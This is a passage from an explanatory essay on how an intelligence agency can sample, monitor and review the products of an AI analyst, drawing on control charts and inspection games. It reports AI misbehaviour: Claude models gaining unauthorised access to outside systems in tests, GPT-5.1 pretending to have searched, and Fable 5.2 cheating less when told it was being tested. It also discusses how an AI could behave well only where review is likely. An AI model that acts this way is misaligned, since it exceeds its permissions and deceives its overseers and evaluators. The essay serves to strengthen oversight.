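It also has better options than pausing every product or none. It could pause only those that share the known cause, or go back to an earlier model version. It could also have its seven reviewers check all 333 warnings before release. They have about 350 hours in ten days, so they could spend an hour on each warning if they dropped their routine sampling. That is half the time they normally take, but they would know which fault to look for.

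If even an hour is too long to wait, an agency could send the warning with a plain statement of the fault and of what nobody has checked. Directive 206 similarly lets an agency in a crisis release a product without full sourcing, provided it reissues the product with the sources as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. For a warning from an AI with a known fault, the deadline should be hours.

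## What if errors share a cause, the system changes, or someone exploits the review?

When an agency projects from 500 readings to 100,000 products, it assumes that each reading is independent evidence, that the AI still works as it did when it wrote the sample, and that nobody has arranged the errors to escape review. A real agency would sometimes break these assumptions itself, if only by trying to save its reviewers' time.

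### Errors that come in groups

Suppose ten products about one country's army all cite the same intercepts. A reviewer who has opened the intercepts for one product can check the other nine quickly, so reviewing 50 groups of ten is faster than reviewing 500 products scattered across the whole output. But most of the ten will be wrong if the AI misread the intercepts and right if it didn't, so the reviewer learns little after checking the first few.

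Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, a term that Leslie Kish introduced in the 1960s. Let m be the number of products in a group, σ² the variance of a single verdict (flawed or sound) and ρ the correlation between any two verdicts in the same group. The variance of a group's total is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from pairing each product with every other. If the verdicts were unrelated, it would be just mσ². Dividing the first expression by the second gives

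design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 500 readings give as much information as about 91 independent ones. If reviewers find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.3% instead of 0.6%, or 3,300 flawed products a month instead of 600. Reading in groups would still give more information per hour if it cut the time per product from two hours to less than 22 minutes (two hours divided by 5.5). The ρ of 0.5 is invented, but an agency could estimate its own by checking how much more often two products from the same group share a verdict than two from different groups.

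Grouping also makes widespread faults harder to catch. If a common-cause error affects 600 products, scattered readings have a 95% chance of catching it. But if those products fill 60 of the 10,000 groups, a random sample of 50 groups has only a 26% chance of including an affected group.

Scattered readings solve both problems for the month that the agency samples, but even a very precise estimate for that month would be a poor forecast for the next. Suppose every flaw comes from a fault that corrupts 600 products, and two such faults occur in an average month. The long-run error rate is 1.2%, but about one month in seven has no flawed products and about one in seven has 2,400 or more.

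A shared cause can also have very rare effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet.

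Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 500 would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the three. Reviewers would probably have had a better chance of noticing the misconfiguration, since it must also have affected runs in which nothing went wrong. The first search missed a whole set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident, so a search can also miss transcripts in groups. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

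### When the AI or the world changes

A new model version, a new source or a crisis can suddenly change the AI's error rate. Readings from before the change are weak evidence of the new rate, so the agency has to start again at about 17 readings a day.

| Time since the change | Products released | Products read | Upper bound if none of those read is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3,300 | 17 | 16% |
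| 1 week | 23,300 | 117 | 2.5% |
| 1 month | 100,000 | 500 | 0.6% |

A model's behaviour can change a lot between versions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used an AI to grade replies in real ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The measured rate of hateful content went up, down and up again, from about 11 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5 to 38 in GPT-5.1, 18 in GPT-5.2 and 39 in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also introduced a new misbehaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

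These models are no longer current, and many of the categories have little to do with analysis, although one covers fabricated facts. The rates are also far too low to track with 500 readings. OpenAI could see the changes because its graders covered about 1.3 million conversations.

Rates also drifted while a single version was in use, and for a typical category this drift was larger than the difference between neighbouring versions. Williams and colleagues caution that some of the drift may come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. An agency should therefore treat a new prompt as a change to the system, and it can't rely on version numbers to detect every shift.

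The OpenAI team was mainly testing a way to predict such changes. They took real conversations with an older version, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new version write the next reply. An agency could do the same with last month's questions and sources. If reviewers read 500 of the new version's products before it was put into use and found no errors, the agency would start with an upper bound of 0.6% on the error rate for that kind of work.

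Most of the team's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate after release. The worst was 21 times too low, mainly because the replay differed from the live system. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change. But they were closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes an agency most needs to know about.

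After a change, the agency could also read a larger share of the new version's products and limit how many it writes. Suppose the new version writes a tenth of the products for two weeks and gets half of the readings. If all 117 of those readings are clean, the bound is 2.5%, so up to about 120 of its 4,700 products could be flawed. If the agency instead switches everything at once and all 233 readings are clean, the bound is tighter, at 1.3%, but up to about 600 of the 46,700 products could be flawed.

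An agency can't phase in a crisis this way, and last month's questions won't resemble the new ones. If an outbreak of war prompts 1,000 products in its first week, reviewers would read only five of them at the usual sampling rate. Finding no errors in those five is compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. The agency should treat the crisis as a separate stratum and read perhaps 100 of its products. If those were also free of errors, the upper bound would fall to about 3%, but the reading would take most of the seven reviewers' week.

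### Control charts

Some changes come without any announcement, for example when a website that the AI relies on starts publishing worse information. Factories watch for unannounced changes with control charts, which plot each period's error rate against limits that chance alone would rarely exceed. Walter Shewhart, who like Harold Dodge worked in the Bell Telephone system, drew up the first in 1924. The limits usually lie three standard errors on either side of the long-run average:

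p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

If an average of 2% of products are flawed and reviewers read 500 a month, the upper limit is 3.9%, so 20 or more flawed products in a month count as a signal. If the true rate stays at 2%, chance will produce a false signal about once in 25 years. The pause rule described earlier compares the AI's error rate with the rate the agency tolerates. A control chart compares it with the AI's own past rate, so it can show that an AI is getting worse before its error rate becomes unacceptable.

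The chart is good at catching large changes. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chart has about an even chance of signalling in the first month, but it would take about eight months on average to detect a rise to 3%. A cumulative sum chart detects small rises sooner. Each month the agency takes the number of flaws reviewers found and subtracts 12, which is slightly more than the ten it expects. It adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero, and investigates when the total reaches ten. At a 3% error rate, the total grows by about three a month, so the alarm comes after about four months on average. However, false alarms are more frequent, occurring roughly every 13 years instead of every 25.

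Even a month is too long to wait to detect a sudden jump in flaws. A weekly chart based on 117 readings would signal at seven flaws. It would catch a jump to a 10% flaw rate within a week about 95% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about every two years.

All these limits assume that errors are unrelated. If a single fault can corrupt hundreds of products at once, monthly error rates will vary more than the formula allows and the chart will signal too often. The agency should then base its limits on how much the rate has varied in normal months, though it will detect changes more slowly.

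### Inspecting someone who can respond

A person with something to hide may move defects to wherever the inspector isn't looking, which doesn't happen with ordinary factory defects. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced such games in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor arms control agreements.

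Suppose an inspector can visit a nuclear plant on only one of two days, and the plant's operator wants to steal material once. The operator can see whether the inspector has come. If the inspector always visits on the same day, the operator steals on the other.

The inspector can choose the day at random, visiting on Monday with probability p and otherwise on Tuesday. A successful theft scores −1 for the inspector, a theft caught in the act scores +1 and no theft scores zero. If the operator steals on Monday, the inspector's average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the operator waits, they steal on Tuesday only if the inspector visited on Monday, so the average score is −p. The two averages are equal when p is 1/3. The inspector's average score is then −1/3 whichever the operator chooses, compared with −1 for any schedule the operator can predict.

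*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general version with any number of days and inspections, and with thefts that differ in value. The best probability of inspecting on a given day doesn't depend on how many thefts have succeeded, so the inspector can follow the plan without knowing about them. If the inspector openly commits to the random schedule, the operator does best to obey the rules as long as any inspections remain.

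An agency can let its sampling rates become known, provided nobody can find out which products it will select. It should also avoid a fixed monthly quota, because once reviewers have used up their 500 readings, anyone who knows this can act without risk of review until the end of the month. If each product instead has an independent 0.5% chance of selection, the workload will vary slightly, but the chance of review will stay the same all month.

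Unpredictability doesn't deter anyone if the chance of getting caught is tiny. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. Suppose a foreign service gains G if a planted falsehood succeeds and loses L if reviewers catch it, perhaps because it loses a valuable double agent. If the chance of getting caught is q, the service gains on average from planting the falsehood when (1 − q)G is greater than qL.

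For a routine product with a 0.5% chance of selection and a reviewer sensitivity of 70%, q is 0.35%. Review then deters only a service that would lose at least about 285 times as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded. If reviewers read one high-stakes product in five, the ratio falls to about six. If they check every such product before anyone acts on it, a loss half as large as the gain is enough to deter the service. All three ratios assume that reviewers spot deliberate deception as often as ordinary mistakes, which is optimistic.

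The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, combines random visits with records that operators submit in advance. Its safeguards glossary gives the example of a fuel factory that sends daily figures for its receipts, products and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice on a random day and compare those figures with what they find. The operator submits the figures before learning of the visit, so it cannot adjust them to match what the inspectors will see.

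An intelligence agency should lock each product and its log before drawing the sample. Otherwise the staff who run the AI could fix the selected products before review, much as FBI field offices could gather missing documents before accuracy reviews they knew were coming. Staff can also distort the results unintentionally by adjusting the AI's prompt until reviewers stop complaining, which removes only the faults that reviewers notice.

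### Planted deception

A foreign intelligence service is an especially difficult opponent because it may need to succeed only once. In 1943, British officers planted false letters on a corpse and arranged for it to wash up in Spain. German intelligence judged the letters genuine, and German commanders reinforced Greece and Sardinia while the Allies prepared to land in Sicily. An informant can also deceive analysts without working for a foreign service. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi informant known as Curveball made up claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and US intelligence included them in its assessments.

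People studied the material closely in both cases, so deception was a problem long before AI. But an AI that gathers its own sources reads far more than any analyst could, including material that a hostile service may have planted.

Suppose a hostile intelligence service gets false material into three of the month's 100,000 products, all of them high-stakes. A random sample of 500 would have a 1.5% chance of including any of them. The upper bound from a clean sample would still be correct, because the agency drew the sample after the material was planted, but it would be far too high to rule out three affected products.

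Reading one high-stakes product in five would raise the chance of reading at least one of the three to 49%. But if reviewers spotted a well-made forgery only one time in ten, the chance of catching at least one would be about 6%. A risk score might not help much, because a careful deceiver will try to make a false claim look well sourced and consistent with what the agency already believes.

Reviewing more products in the same way is therefore a poor defence. When a source supports a high-stakes judgment, reviewers should ask how the agency got it and whether evidence obtained by a completely different route agrees. They could sample sources as well as products, giving more weight to sources that many important judgments depend on.

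### An AI that notices the test

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This matters if a model behaves better in a test than at work. OpenAI has reported that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

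The effect may also change from one version to the next. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but if the pattern holds, a test that was accurate for the old version could understate how often the new one cheats.

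The developer's figures don't establish how much this matters. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) objects that the company's report on the related Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Sampling real products avoids much of the problem. The AI writes each product for a real reader, and the agency picks the sample afterwards, so the task contains no clue about which products will be reviewed. Real work also looks less like a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed about 99% to 100% of runs from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The low rate for replayed conversations is another reason to try out a new version on last month's questions.

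But real products show only how the AI behaves in situations that have already arisen. To find out how it would handle the first hours of a war, the agency still has to simulate them, and the AI may recognise that it is in an exercise. If the AI could learn that reviewers read high-stakes products far more often than routine ones, it might take care only with the high-stakes ones. The agency should therefore keep its sampling rates out of the AI's prompts and sources.

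An AI reviewer may also behave differently when it is being tested. If the agency measures the reviewer's sensitivity with a separate set of 1,000 planted errors, the reviewer may recognise the set and check it more carefully than usual. Mixing the planted errors into the ordinary flow of products a few at a time would make them harder to recognise.
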